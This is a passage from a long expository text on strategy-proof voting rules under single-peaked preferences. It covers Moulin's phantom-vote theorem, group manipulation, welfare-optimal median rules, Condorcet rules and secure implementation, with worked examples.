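We still have to prove that the outcome is always the median of the n reports and the n + 1 numbers c_0 to c_n. (c_0 and c_n are at opposite ends, so including them doesn't change the median.) Let x be the outcome for some list of reports, and suppose first that nobody reported x. Let k voters be above x and n − k below. If we move the reports above x to 100 and the others to 0, one at a time, the outcome stays at x throughout, so x = c_k. Of the other 2n numbers, n are at or below x (the n − k lower reports and c_0 to c_(k−1)), and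 n are at or above x (the k higher reports and c_(k+1) to c_n). So x is the median.

Suppose j voters report x itself and k report values above it. We push all the other reports to the extremes as before. Lowering the j reports from x to 0 then changes the outcome to c_k. This cannot raise the outcome, so c_k ≤ x. Raising the j reports to 100 instead shows that c_(k+j) ≥ x. So n − k reports and at least k + 1 of the values c_0 to c_n are at or below x, while k + j reports and at least n − k − j + 1 of those values are at or above x. Each total is at least n + 1 out of 2n + 1, so x is again the median, which completes the proof.

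With the phantom votes at 20, 40, 60 and 80, the outcome of 40 lies between the peaks of three voters and those of the other two. If the three reported 0 and the two reported 100, the outcome would still be 40, because c_2 = 40. A rule's outcomes in these extreme cases determine its outcomes in all cases.

The arithmetic mean must therefore be open to manipulation, because it is anonymous and efficient, but adding four fixed numbers and taking the median does not reproduce it. If our five voters can only pick whole percentages, the theorem still allows 4,598,126 different rules, one for each way to place the four phantom votes. If voters could hold any ranking, only dictatorships would remain.

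### Rules that are not efficient or not anonymous

Without the efficiency requirement, c_0 need not be 0 and c_n need not be 100, so they no longer cancel out and the rule has n + 1 phantom votes instead of n − 1. The outcome always lies between the lowest and highest phantom votes.

Suppose a law requires our group to spend between 15 and 60 per cent of its surplus on roads. With three phantom votes at 15 and three at 60, the rule selects the voters' median peak if it is within these limits and the nearest limit if it is not. The rule is strategy-proof, but it is inefficient if all five voters want to spend less than 15 per cent. Six phantom votes at the same value would fix the outcome regardless of how the five vote.

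Dropping anonymity instead means that it matters who reports what. With two voters, there are four extreme cases. Let a_0 be the outcome if both report 100, a_1 the outcome if only voter 1 reports 0, a_2 the outcome if only voter 2 reports 0, and a_12 the outcome if both report 0. When the peaks are p_1 and p_2, the outcome is

min{a_0, max(p_1, a_1), max(p_2, a_2), max(p_1, p_2, a_12)}.

The formula comes from applying the interval argument twice. For a given report by voter 2, voter 1 faces an interval from l to h and gets min{h, max(p_1, l)}, which is the median of p_1, l and h. Both l and h depend on voter 2's report, and each is the outcome of a strategy-proof rule for voter 2 alone. The same argument therefore gives l = min{a_1, max(p_2, a_12)} and h = min{a_0, max(p_2, a_2)}. Substituting these into the first expression gives the formula.

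If the rule is efficient, a_0 = 100 and a_12 = 0, which leaves a_1 and a_2 to choose:

- If both are 50, the outcome is the median of the two peaks and 50.
- If a_1 = 100 and a_2 = 0, the outcome is always p_2, so voter 2 is a dictator.
- If a_1 = 60 and a_2 = 40, voter 2 has more influence, but not all of it. With peaks at 10 and 90, the outcome is 60 if voter 2 is the one at 90, and 40 if she is the one at 10.

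Two business partners with unequal shares could use a rule like the last one.

Each rule for n voters has one number a_S for every group S of voters, including the empty group. This number is the outcome when the members of S report 0 and everyone else reports 100, and adding members to S can never raise it. Moulin's min–max formula takes the larger of a_S and the highest peak in S for each group, then selects the smallest of the results. It uses 2^n numbers, or 32 for five voters.

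Weymark first proves the min–max formula by adding one voter at a time, then derives the phantom votes from it. If the rule is anonymous, a_S depends only on the size of S, so the 2^n numbers reduce to n + 1. He also shows that the theorems hold whether the options form a continuous range or a finite list, such as candidates ordered from left to right.

### Why only the peaks can matter

Moulin considered only rules that ask voters for their peaks. If a strategy-proof rule can select every option, it cannot make good use of the extra information in complete rankings.

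With two voters, such a rule must select y whenever both like y best. If the outcome is y for some pair of rankings and voter 1 switches to a ranking with y on top, the outcome must stay at y, because otherwise she would do better to report her old ranking. The same applies when voter 2 then switches.

Now fix voter 2's ranking, and suppose that voter 1 can reach x and z but nothing between them. Let y be an option in this gap. If voter 1's peak is y, she gets whichever of x and z she prefers, which could be either one depending on the rest of her ranking. In both cases, voter 2 could have made y the outcome by pretending that y was her favourite too. Since the rule is strategy-proof, voter 2 must like both x and z at least as much as y. This contradicts single-peakedness, because y lies between them. So there is no gap, and voter 1 gets the reachable option nearest her peak, however she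 ranks the others.

Weymark states that, for any number of voters, a strategy-proof rule depends only on the peaks exactly when the options it can select form an unbroken stretch of the axis. An efficient rule meets this condition because it must select x when x is everyone's favourite, so it can select any option on the axis. The theorem therefore holds without Moulin's restriction to rules that depend only on peaks.

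The condition on the options matters. *Optimal Mechanism Design without Money* (Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi, 2013) gives a counterexample with two voters and options 1, 2 and 3. The rule selects option 1 if both voters prefer it to option 3, and option 3 otherwise. This rule is strategy-proof, but the voters' peaks are not always enough to determine the outcome, because a voter whose favourite is option 2 could prefer option 1 to option 3 or the reverse. This is possible only because the rule never selects option 2.

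A group that wants both strategy-proofness and efficiency must therefore ignore how strongly its members feel, as majority voting does. Under any rule that counted the strength of feeling voters reported, they would have a reason to exaggerate.

### Groups cannot manipulate either

A rule is group strategy-proof if no group of voters can coordinate their reports to make every member better off. Every generalised median rule meets this condition, which is stricter than ruling out manipulation by single voters.

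Let x be the outcome when everyone is honest, and suppose a group would like to move it to some y on the right of x. Each member must have a peak to the right of x, or she would prefer x to y. So none of the real and phantom votes at x or below belong to the group, and these votes make up more than half of the total. Whatever the members report, the median therefore stays at x or below. The same argument applies to moves to the left.

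In the example, the voters at 70 and 90 would like to spend more than 30. But as long as the other three report 10, 20 and 30, the median cannot exceed 30, whatever these two report. Any larger group that could raise it would have to include someone who prefers 30 to the new outcome. She might join for a bribe, but the theorem does not cover bribes because it assumes that voters care only about the outcome of the vote.

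According to Weymark, Moulin noted that his theorems remain true if group strategy-proofness replaces strategy-proofness. Researchers later found that every strategy-proof rule on the full set of single-peaked preferences is also group strategy-proof.

### Choosing the phantom votes by their effect on welfare

Moulin's theorem leaves open where to put the phantom votes. One way to choose their positions is by how far the outcome is from what the voters want. This requires a measure of how much a voter loses when the outcome moves away from her peak, which single-peakedness alone does not provide.

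Suppose first that each voter's loss equals the distance from her peak to the outcome. Then the ordinary median always minimizes the total loss. Moving the outcome from 30 to 40 brings it 10 closer to two voters and takes it 10 further from the other three, so the total distance rises by 10. Moving it in the other direction also raises the total. With this measure of loss, requiring a strategy-proof rule therefore doesn't increase the group's total loss.

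If large losses matter more than proportionally, the answer changes. A common choice is to square the distances, and then the arithmetic mean minimises the total loss:

| Outcome | How the group arrives at it | Total distance | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | All phantom votes at 0 | 170 | 10,500 |
| 30 | Ordinary median | 130 | 5,700 |
| 40 | Phantom votes at 20, 40, 60, 80 | 140 | 4,800 |
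| 44 | Arithmetic mean of honest reports | 144 | 4,720 |
| 50 | All phantom votes at 50 | 150 | 4,900 |

The mean is not strategy-proof. Gershkov and colleagues trace the objection to a letter the scientist Francis Galton published in 1907, in which he warned that averaging would give power "to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness". The practical question is therefore which generalised median rule comes closest to the mean. In this example, evenly spaced phantom votes do nearly as well.

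Suppose the organisers know only that each voter's peak is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, independently of the others. Let c be the phantom vote that is the outcome when k of the five peaks lie above it and the rest below. The higher peaks are on average at (100 + c)/2 and the lower ones at c/2, so the expected mean of all five is c/2 + 10k. To minimise the squared loss, c should equal this mean, which gives c = 20k. The best phantom votes are therefore 20, 40, 60 and 80.

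*New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) proves the general result for any number of voters, using the L2 norm, which is based on squared distances. It also shows that evenly spaced phantom votes give the only strategy-proof rule that is proportional. A rule is proportional if, when some voters want to spend the whole budget and the rest want to spend nothing, the share of the budget spent equals the share of voters who want to spend it. If two of five voters report 100 and the other three report 0, the outcome must be 40.

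The proof of Moulin's theorem shows why there can be only one such rule. Proportionality fixes the outcome in every extreme case, and these outcomes determine all the others. This is also why Jennings and colleagues do not need to assume anonymity, which Freeman, Pennock and others assumed in an earlier proof. The averaging rule is proportional too, and if our five voters exaggerate as much as they can under it, the outcome is again 40.

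Evenly spaced phantom votes have a further advantage when the number of voters can change. If two groups separately reach the same outcome, we would expect them to reach it when they vote together. Jennings and colleagues prove that an anonymous strategy-proof rule guarantees this only if it places its phantom votes in the same pattern for any number of voters. A rule that used the ordinary median for small groups and evenly spaced phantom votes for large ones would not guarantee this.

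Peaks are rarely spread evenly over all the options, however. Gershkov and colleagues (in the 2013 paper) work out the best phantom votes for other distributions when the group must choose from a finite list of options. Each voter has a type, a number between 0 and 1 that determines both her favourite and how much she cares. Her satisfaction with an option is a straight-line function of her type, and the organisers know how types are distributed but not any individual's type. Under mild conditions on the distribution, the number of phantom votes to place on the first k options is

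n × (t − c)/(C − c), rounded down.

Here t is the type that is indifferent between option k and the next one, c is the average of the types below t, and C is the average of those above it.

If all types are equally likely, the fraction equals t, and each option gets phantom votes in proportion to its expected share of first preferences. Suppose a committee of five chooses among three budgets, and 30 per cent of people like the small one best, 40 per cent the medium one and 30 per cent the large one. The formula puts one phantom vote on the small budget, two on the medium one and one on the large one. The committee then chooses the small or the large budget only if at least four of its five members rank it first, and otherwise chooses the medium one.

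With only two options, the formula gives the best majority threshold, which is a simple majority if the situation is symmetric and the number of voters is odd. If an option becomes more attractive, it gets more phantom votes. Gershkov and colleagues also show that in a large electorate the best strategy-proof rule does almost as well as a planner who knew everyone's type. The loss from requiring honesty therefore matters mainly in small groups.

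Their 2016 paper extends the analysis to other preferences and examines how the thresholds should vary. In a large society where voters' types are independent, using the same majority requirement for every option is nearly optimal. If the type that matters is income, and inequality is in the range found in Western democracies, the best requirement is about two thirds. Most people in such countries earn less than the average, so a simple majority would follow the median voter, whereas total welfare depends on the average one. If voters' types are correlated, for example because they all respond to the same economic shock, the requirement has to change from option to option.

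These calculations are only as reliable as their assumptions about how much voters care and what they are likely to want. The organisers must also commit to the phantom votes before anyone reports, because if they estimated the distribution from the reports, voters could influence the phantom votes and the rule might no longer be strategy-proof. In 1991, 658 members of the German parliament chose among four proposals for the location of parliament and government. For a vote of that size, Gershkov and colleagues count 47,698,420 generalised median rules from which the organisers could choose.

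### A case for the median without strategic voters

Comparing rules by welfare supports the ordinary median only for some measures of loss. Nakada and Yoshimura (2026), in *Peak-Robust Voting Rules*, give a reason to choose it that requires neither a measure of loss nor any assumption about strategic voting. They treat the peaks as data and the rule as a statistical estimate of the group's opinion. The estimate should not depend too much on what the organisers cannot observe or on a few extreme values.

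Their main condition is peak-robustness, which assumes that the organisers know the voters' peaks but not the rest of their rankings. A rule is peak-robust if it never selects an option that, given the peaks, might lose a majority vote to one it rejects. Evenly spaced phantom votes fail this condition for our five voters, because the outcome is 40 and a majority, the voters at 10, 20 and 30, prefer 30.

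If a peak-robust rule always selects a single option, it must select the median peak when the number of voters is odd, because every other option loses to the median by Black's theorem. Nakada and Yoshimura also allow rules that select several options and leave the final choice open. A rule that always selects every option is peak-robust, since it excludes no option that could win. To rule out such cases, they require the rule to be efficient as well. It must also be tail-invariant, which means that changing only the lowest and highest peaks does not affect the outcome if the peaks between them stay the same. The median rule is the only one that meets all three conditions.

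The proof shows that a peak-robust rule that selects more than one option must select all of them. Efficiency permits this only if each end of the axis is some voter's peak. But if those peaks are then moved inwards, tail invariance requires the rule to keep selecting every option, even though some are now inefficient.

A weaker version of peak-robustness excludes only options that are certain to lose to a rejected one. Together with several other conditions, it leads to rules that discard a fixed number of peaks at each end and select everything between the remaining peaks. Discarding one peak at each end would give our group the range from 20 to 70, which is too wide to be a decision but could serve as a shortlist.

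Robustness and strategy-proofness are independent arguments for the median. Nakada and Yoshimura point out that when the number of voters is even, a rule may meet their three conditions without being strategy-proof. Any rule that always selects one of the two middle peaks meets the conditions, but if it switches between the two depending on the other reports, voters may be able to manipulate it.

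## The conditions under which honest reporting is a dominant strategy

Under the median rule, the voter with peak 20 does at least as well by reporting honestly as by misreporting, whatever the other four voters report. A change in the rule, in the information required on the ballot or in her preferences can give her a reason to misreport.

### Single-peaked preferences under other rules

Suppose seven voters choose among L, C and R by plurality rule, and L wins any tie. Their rankings are all single-peaked on the axis L, C, R:

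| Number of voters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | L | C | R |
| 3 | C | L | R |
| 1 | R | C | L |

If everyone votes honestly, L and C get three votes each and L wins the tie, which is the worst result for the last voter, whose peak is R. If she votes for C instead, C wins by 4 votes to 3, so honest voting is not even a Nash equilibrium here. Under the median rule, she would get C by honestly naming R, because C is the median peak.

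Donald Trump's first 17 wins in the 2016 Republican presidential primaries all came without a majority of the vote. In *Strategy-Proofness, IIA, and Majority Rule*, Dasgupta and Maskin (2020) use a stylised version of that contest in which John Kasich's supporters can stop Trump by voting for Marco Rubio, but only if they act together and know how the others will vote.

The Borda rule asks for full rankings, but a voter can still gain by misreporting hers. Suppose three voters rank a > b > c, one ranks b > a > c, and one ranks b > c > a. With two points for first place, one for second and none for third, a and b get 7 points each, and a wins under a tie-breaking rule that favors it. The voter who ranks b > a > c can then report b > c > a, which takes a point from a and makes b win. Her false ranking has the same peak as her true one and is single-peaked on the same axis, so nobody could tell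 from her ballot that she was lying.

Under range voting, voters grade each option and the highest total wins. Dasgupta and Maskin describe a voter who thinks one candidate deserves 8 out of 10 and the other 7, but who does best by giving them 10 and 1. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that a strategy-proof rule that almost never produces ties can use only the voters' rankings, so no grading scale would make range voting strategy-proof.

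By Moulin's theorem, the generalised median rules are the only anonymous and efficient rules that make honest reporting a dominant strategy for all single-peaked preferences on a fixed axis. More rules have this property if the organisers know more about the preferences, for example that they are symmetric around the peak.

### Why the Condorcet winner is safe, and when it is not

The Condorcet rule, which selects the Condorcet winner, is strategy-proof as long as there always is one, whether or not preferences are single-peaked. Elkind and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose a wins when everybody is honest, and a voter who prefers b to a wants b to win. A majority that does not include her prefers a to b. Whatever she reports, that majority still ranks a above b, so b cannot be the Condorcet winner. The same argument applies to a group of voters who all prefer b to a.

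Campbell and Kelly (2003), in *A strategy-proofness characterization of majority rule*, proved a converse. Suppose the number of voters is odd, there are at least three options, and a rule is defined for every profile with a Condorcet winner. If the rule is strategy-proof, is not a dictatorship and can select any option, it must be the Condorcet rule.

Most of their proof shows that an option must win if more than half of the voters rank it first. Now suppose that x is the Condorcet winner but the rule selects another option y. A majority prefers x to y, and fewer than half of the voters rank x first, so some voter prefers x to y without ranking x first. If she moves x to the top of her ballot, x still cannot win, or she would have gained by misreporting. Since x is still the Condorcet winner, we can repeat the step with other voters until more than half of them rank x first and x still loses.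 This contradicts the first part of the proof.

The theorem fails with two voters. A Condorcet winner exists only if both have the same favourite, so neither can name a different favourite without leaving the profiles on which the rule is defined. Even a rule that always selects voter 1's second choice is therefore strategy-proof. According to Elkind and colleagues, Campbell and Kelly later proved a version for even numbers of voters, which requires the rule to be anonymous and to treat all options alike.

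Campbell and Kelly's theorem is compatible with Moulin's, which allows many rules, because the two theorems apply to different sets of preferences. Take the rule that selects the leftmost peak on the axis a, b, c. When preferences are single-peaked, no voter can gain by misreporting. But suppose two voters rank b first and a third ranks the options c, a, b. The rule selects b, her worst option, and she can get a by naming it as her peak. Campbell and Kelly's theorem covers this case because b is the Condorcet winner both before and after her misreport. Moulin's does not, because she ranks the middle option last, so her true preferences are not single-peaked.

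### Manufacturing a cycle

An election official can hardly require that the ballots together produce a Condorcet winner, because a voter would have to see everyone else's ballot to know whether her own was allowed. Campbell and Kelly acknowledge that this limits the uses of their theorem.

If voters may submit any ranking, a voter can create a cycle on purpose:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 3's false report |
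|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | a | b | c | c |
| Middle | b | c | b | a |
| Worst | c | a | a | b |

The three true rankings are single-peaked on the axis a, b, c. Option b beats both a and c by 2 votes to 1, so it wins if everyone is honest. With voter 3's false report, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. If the group's rule settles such cycles in favour of c, perhaps because c is the status quo, voter 3 gets her favourite.

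Settling the cycle in favour of another option only changes which voter has an incentive to misreport. Whichever option wins, the voter who ranks it first may have created the cycle by swapping her other two options. Campbell and Kelly state more generally that under any rule that selects the Condorcet winner when there is one, and some option when there isn't, some voter can gain by misreporting in a profile that has a Condorcet winner.

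Dasgupta and Maskin propose settling cycles by a random draw from the Smith set, the smallest group of options that each beat every option outside the group. In the example, this set contains all three options, so voter 3's misreport could give her a, her worst option. By Dasgupta and Maskin's definition, a misreport succeeds only if every outcome it can lead to is better than the honest one, so hers fails. This standard is lenient, because a voter might still gain on average from the draw. If c is worth 10 to voter 3, b is worth 1 and a is worth nothing, an equal chance of all three is worth 3.7 on average, and she may well prefer it to the certainty of b.

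Asking voters only for their peaks is a more reliable solution. Voter 3's true and false rankings both put c first, so they produce the same ballot. The peaks are a, b and c, and the median is b. Voter 3 can't create a cycle because the ballot doesn't record how she ranks a and b.

To find the median, however, the clerk must know the axis in advance. This is easy for tax rates or temperatures. In *Manipulation and Single-Peakedness*, Penn, Patty and Gailmard (2011) examine procedures that do not use a predetermined axis, even though the voters' preferences are single-peaked on one. They prove that honesty is a dominant strategy under such a procedure only if the procedure is a dictatorship. Any single ranking is single-peaked on some axis, so a procedure without a fixed axis cannot rule out any ranking. Penn and colleagues conclude that the vast majority of real lawmaking systems give members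 a reason to vote insincerely, even on one-dimensional issues.

### What sets majority rule apart

The median rule selects the Condorcet winner when preferences are single-peaked, but so far it is only one of many safe rules. Dasgupta and Maskin show which further requirements leave it as the only one. They model a very large electorate and ask for a rule that is strategy-proof, anonymous and efficient, and that almost never produces ties. They add two conditions on how the rule treats the options:

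- Neutrality: the rule does not favour any option because of its name or position.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if an option wins, it still wins after some of the losing options drop out.

Only majority rule, here meaning the Condorcet rule, can meet all these conditions for a given set of possible preferences. It does so whenever those preferences cannot produce a majority cycle.

When only x and y are available, an anonymous and neutral rule under which extra votes never hurt an option must choose the one the majority prefers. Independence requires the winner among many options to beat every other option in a two-way vote, which makes it the Condorcet winner. With phantom votes at 20, 40, 60 and 80, our five voters choose 40. But if only 30 and 40 were available, a neutral rule would have to select 30, because three of the five prefer it.

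Dasgupta and Maskin define strategy-proofness for groups because a single voter has no influence in an electorate of that size, but their result only requires ruling out manipulation by arbitrarily small groups. Whether the result is convincing depends mainly on whether neutrality is a reasonable requirement. Neutrality is hard to object to when the options are candidates, but a group choosing a budget may have good reasons to favour the status quo or make increases difficult. In that case, Moulin's larger family of rules is the relevant one.

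### Voters whose preferences have a valley

The politician from earlier, who ranks tax rates in the order 20, 70, 40, sits on a committee with two colleagues whose peaks are 70 and 40. Under the median rule, her honest report produces 40, her worst outcome. If she reports 70, the outcome is 70.

Under the median rule, a voter with single-peaked preferences can safely be honest even if nobody else has such preferences, because the proof that the rule is strategy-proof uses only the voter's own preferences and what the others report. The Condorcet rule doesn't guarantee this, because it requires the whole profile to have a Condorcet winner.

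For the median rule with an odd number of voters (at least three), single-peakedness is also necessary. Suppose x lies between a voter's peak and y, but she prefers y to x. If half of the other voters report x and half report y, the median is x if she reports her peak and y if she reports y. So any voter whose preferences are not single-peaked would gain by misreporting in some situation.

Under other generalised median rules, honesty is best for a wider range of preferences, because a voter can reach fewer outcomes. Suppose all four phantom votes are at 50, and consider a voter with peak 30. She can affect the outcome only if the other four reports are all below 50 or all above it. If they are all below, she can reach any outcome from the highest of them up to 50, and if they are all above, any outcome from 50 up to the lowest of them. Honesty is therefore best for her if she likes the outcome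 less and less as spending rises from 30 to 50, and likes nothing above 50 better than 50 itself. The rest of her ranking doesn't matter, so she may prefer 0 to 20, or 90 to 60, even though each of these preferences creates a valley.

According to Campbell and Kelly, the economists Salvador Barberà, Jordi Massó and Alejandro Neme found in 1999 the largest set of preferences on which each generalised median rule is strategy-proof. These sets all have a generalised form of single-peakedness.

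Chatterji and Massó (2018), in *On Strategy-proofness and the Salience of Single-peakedness*, ask what voters' preferences must look like if some rule is strategy-proof and anonymous, depends only on the voters' favourites, and selects any option that everyone likes best. They do not assume that the options lie on an axis. Their main theorem requires an even number of voters and a sufficiently varied set of possible preferences.

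Chatterji and Massó split the voters into two equal camps. Option x prevails over y if the rule selects x when one camp names x and the other names y. With the phantom votes at 50, for example, 40 prevails over 30 because it is closer to 50 on the same side. If the camps name 30 and 80, the rule selects 50, so neither prevails over the other. Chatterji and Massó prove that this relation always puts the options in a partial order, and that the rule selects the lowest option in the order that is at least as high as both camps' favourites. They call a voter's preferences semilattice single-peaked on this order if, whatever the other camp names, she likes the result of her camp naming her favourite at least as much as the result of it naming anything else.

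This condition only restates that nobody gains by misreporting, so the theorem's substantive claim is that the order must exist. With the phantom votes at 50, the condition allows exactly the preferences described above, including those with valleys. Well-behaved strategy-proof rules therefore require a condition related to single-peakedness, but not necessarily single-peakedness on a line.

### Voters who want the project far away

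Residents along a road who want a polluting factory as far away as possible have single-dipped preferences, the reverse of single-peaked ones. Such preferences also rule out majority cycles, but they allow far fewer strategy-proof rules. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (Alcalde-Unzu, Gallo and Vorsatz, 2024) cites two earlier papers proving that every such rule has at most two possible outcomes. If the rule is also efficient, these must be the two ends of the road, because each end has to win when everybody likes it best.

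Honest reporting can fail when there is a third possible outcome. Suppose two residents each name an end of the road, and the factory goes in the middle if they disagree. A resident who lives in the middle likes the right end best, the left end second and the middle least. If her neighbour names the left end, answering honestly would give her the worst outcome, so she will name the left end too. Her preferences are not single-peaked; if they were, a compromise would never be her worst outcome.

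Some projects give some people single-peaked preferences and others single-dipped ones. Dog owners may want a dog park nearby, while neighbours who dislike dogs want it far away. According to Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues, Dolors Berga and Shigehiro Serizawa proved in 2000 that the impossibility theorem of Gibbard and Satterthwaite applies again if every voter may have any single-peaked or any single-dipped preferences. Every strategy-proof rule with more than two possible outcomes is then a dictatorship.

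Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues show that honest reporting can be a dominant strategy when everyone knows which voters have single-peaked preferences and which have single-dipped ones, for instance from a register of dog owners. They prove that every strategy-proof rule then works in two steps. First, the voters with single-peaked preferences report their peaks, which narrows the choice to one option or two neighbouring ones. If two are left, the voters with single-dipped preferences help to decide between them.

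Suppose there are five sites along a road, numbered 1 to 5, and two dog owners. If both name site 3 or lower, the park goes to the higher of the two sites they name. If both name site 4 or higher, it goes to the lower of the two. If one names site 3 or lower and the other names site 4 or higher, the neighbours choose between sites 3 and 4 by majority vote. Nobody can gain by lying about her favourite or worst site, but a dog owner might gain if she could pass as a dog hater.

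### How much a manipulator has to know

The politician with the valley needed to know what both her colleagues would report. If one of them had reported 20 instead of 70 or 40, an honest report would have given her 20, her favourite, and a report of 70 would have lost it. Blin and Satterthwaite (1977), in *On Preferences, Beliefs, and Manipulation within Voting Situations*, showed that no voting procedure short of a dictatorship frees voters from having to consider what the others want. One voter can therefore also manipulate another by misleading her about what the others want. Single-peaked voters avoid this problem under a generalised median rule, but voters with valleys still face it.

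Yoshimura (2026), in *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, measures how well a rule resists voters who want to take no risks. Each voter names one option and may have any preferences with a single favourite. A misreport is safe if, given the reports she already knows, it can never leave her worse off than honesty and may leave her better off. Yoshimura counts how many other reports a voter must know before she can have a safe misreport. For a generalised median rule, the answer is

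1 + min(ℓ, r),

where ℓ is the number of phantom votes at the lowest option and r the number at the highest.

With five voters, the ordinary median rule has two phantom votes at each end, so a manipulator must know at least three of the other four reports. Knowing one of those reports is enough under the other generalised median rules introduced with Moulin's theorem, which have four phantom votes all at 0, all at 50, or at 20, 40, 60 and 80.

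Suppose one of five voters would like to spend nothing on roads but, if there is to be any spending, wants as much as possible. With evenly spaced phantom votes, the outcome can be 0 only if all five voters report 0. Once she learns that one colleague will report a positive number, she knows the outcome cannot be 0, so she can report 100 without risk. Under the ordinary median rule, she would have to know that three colleagues will report positive numbers.

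Yoshimura also proves a limit for a much wider class of rules. Suppose a rule is anonymous, selects any option that everyone names, and never drops a winner because another voter switches to it. Then there is some situation in which a voter who knows half of the reports, rounded up, can safely misreport. When the number of voters is odd, the median rule is the only generalised median rule that reaches this limit.

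*Comparing Generalized Median Voter Schemes According to their Manipulability* (Arribillaga and Massó, 2016) compares these rules by the preferences with which a voter could ever gain from a misreport. Yoshimura points out that the median rule is among the most manipulable by that measure, since every outcome remains possible whatever any one voter reports. A rule that keeps the status quo unless everyone names the same alternative offers few opportunities for manipulation. But under that rule, a voter who prefers q to the status quo and learns that one colleague will name q can safely name it too, even if q is not her favourite, because her favourite can no longer win.

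Which measure matters more depends on what voters know. In a small committee that has discussed the matter for weeks, everyone may know all the reports in advance, and then the number of opportunities matters more. In a secret ballot among thousands, hardly anyone could know half the reports, so the other measure matters more. Slinko and White (2008), in *Is It Ever Safe to Vote Strategically?*, use an older definition of safety, which concerns a voter who doesn't know how many people with similar preferences will cast the same strategic vote. They prove that, with three or more options, every non-dictatorial rule that can select each option sometimes allows her a strategic vote that cannot backfire, however many of them join her.

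### Groups that know only their own votes

When all preferences are single-peaked, no group can manipulate a generalised median rule. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026), in *Obvious group manipulations in voting*, ask what groups can do when voters may have any ranking. The members of a group know one another's preferences and can agree on their reports, but they know nothing about how outsiders will vote. They compare the outcomes that remain possible if they are honest with those that remain possible if they misreport. The misreport is an obvious manipulation in either of two cases:

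- Honesty leaves open some outcome that every member likes less than everything the misreport could lead to.
- The misreport leaves open some outcome that every member likes better than everything honesty could lead to.

Suppose three of our five voters all consider 40 the worst figure, and one of them likes 20 best while the other two like 70 best. If these three report honestly under the median rule, the remaining two voters can bring about 40 by both reporting it. If all three report 70, the outcome is 70 whatever the remaining two report. The three can therefore be sure of avoiding the figure they all like least without knowing anything about the remaining two.

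Two voters can never do this under the median rule with five voters, because the other three can still produce any outcome. Arribillaga and colleagues give a formula for how large a group each generalised median rule can withstand. With four or more options, no such rule that treats voters equally can withstand groups of half the voters or more, so the median rule does as well as possible when the number of voters is odd. Evenly spaced phantom votes do not protect against even one voter. Suppose she likes 0 best and 10 least. If she reports honestly, the outcome can be anywhere from 0 to 80, but if she reports 100, it must be between 20 and 100 and so cannot be 10.

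Arribillaga and colleagues prove that, with at least three options, a rule based only on voters' favourites is immune to obvious manipulation by groups of every size only if it is a dictatorship. They also consider rules that use full rankings. With at least three voters and three options, some group can obviously manipulate any such rule that always selects an option ranked first by more than half of the voters. The one possible exception is the case of exactly four voters and three options, in which the Borda rule is immune.

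These results and Yoshimura's both favour the ordinary median over medians with other phantom votes when some voters' preferences may have valleys. They do not show how often such voters could gain by misreporting, because a rule counts as vulnerable in both studies if even one combination of preferences makes this possible.

### Whether voters can see that honesty is best

Even a voter with single-peaked preferences may not realise that she has a dominant strategy. Suppose the voter with peak 20 considers reporting 60. The outcome could be 90 if she is honest, whereas it could be 20 if she reports 60 and the other four all report 20. Honesty is at least as good against every set of reports by the others, but to see this she has to hold those reports fixed and compare case by case.

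In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard, obvious strategy-proofness, for people who do not reason in this way. Whenever a voter has to act, the worst outcome she could get by being honest must be at least as good for her as the best she could get by being dishonest. Whether a rule meets the standard can depend on how the organisers run the vote, because they may ask voters one at a time or in several rounds.

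The rule that selects the lowest peak can meet this condition if a clerk starts at 0 and slowly raises the figure until somebody says stop. A voter with peak 30 should wait until the figure reaches 30. Before then, stopping gives her the current figure, while waiting gives her something between that figure and 30, which she likes at least as much. At 30, stopping gives her exactly what she wants.

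No such procedure exists for the median rule with three or more voters. Someone must be the first voter whose action depends on her peak, and she then knows nothing about the others' peaks. Her worst outcome from acting honestly is an extreme that she dislikes, which wins if the others all want it. Her best outcome from misreporting is her favourite, which wins if the others all share her peak. The worst case of honesty is therefore worse than the best case of misreporting, however the clerk arranges the vote. In 2020, Arribillaga, Massó and Neme determined which generalised median rules meet Li's standard.

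The organisers may therefore have to choose between two kinds of protection. The lowest-peak rule is easier for voters with single-peaked preferences to understand, but a voter whose preferences have a valley may need only one other report to exploit it safely.

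## Other equilibria of the median rule, and the equilibrium of averaging

Under the median rule, a voter with single-peaked preferences can never do better than by reporting her peak, but she can often do just as well by reporting something else. Suppose all five voters report 95. The median is 95, and no voter can change it alone, because the other four reports keep it there. This is a Nash equilibrium, although all five would rather have 90. The same is true of any number that all five report, so every outcome from 0 to 100 can occur in equilibrium.

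Other dishonest equilibria are harmless. Rollmann points out in *Voting over Resource Allocation* that if the median voter is honest, the others can misreport without affecting the outcome, as long as they stay on their own side of her peak.

There are good reasons to doubt that five voters would get stuck at 95. Müller (2022), in *Strategy-Proofness and Participation in Collective Decisions*, notes that such equilibria do not survive if voters sometimes make mistakes or if groups can act together. If the voter at 20 thinks that two of the others might report low numbers, she does better to report honestly. But people do not always use a dominant strategy. Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007), in *Secure implementation*, cite experiments on auctions and public projects in which very few subjects reported their true valuations, although doing so was a dominant strategy.

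### Secure implementation

Saijo and colleagues therefore require more than strategy-proofness. A voting procedure securely implements a rule if every voter always has a dominant strategy, and both these strategies and every Nash equilibrium lead to the outcome the rule prescribes. Voters may still misreport in equilibrium, but this doesn't change the outcome.

They prove that a rule can be securely implemented if and only if it is strategy-proof and has the rectangular property. Let r\* be the voters' honest reports and r any other set of reports, and let u_i measure voter i's true satisfaction. The property requires that, if

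u_i(r_i\*, r_−i) = u_i(r_i, r_−i) for every voter i,

then r and r\* produce the same outcome. In words, if no voter would be better or worse off by switching alone from her false report to her honest one, the false reports must together give the same result as the honest ones. With two voters, the honest and false reports form the four corners of a rectangle, which explains the name.

To see that the two conditions are enough, suppose false reports r form a Nash equilibrium. No voter can then gain by switching to an honest report, and under a strategy-proof rule no voter can lose by it either. The equation above therefore holds for everyone, and by the rectangular property the outcome is the one honest reports would give. Saijo and colleagues also show that more elaborate procedures don't help, because if any procedure securely implements a rule, asking voters for their preferences and applying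 the rule does too.

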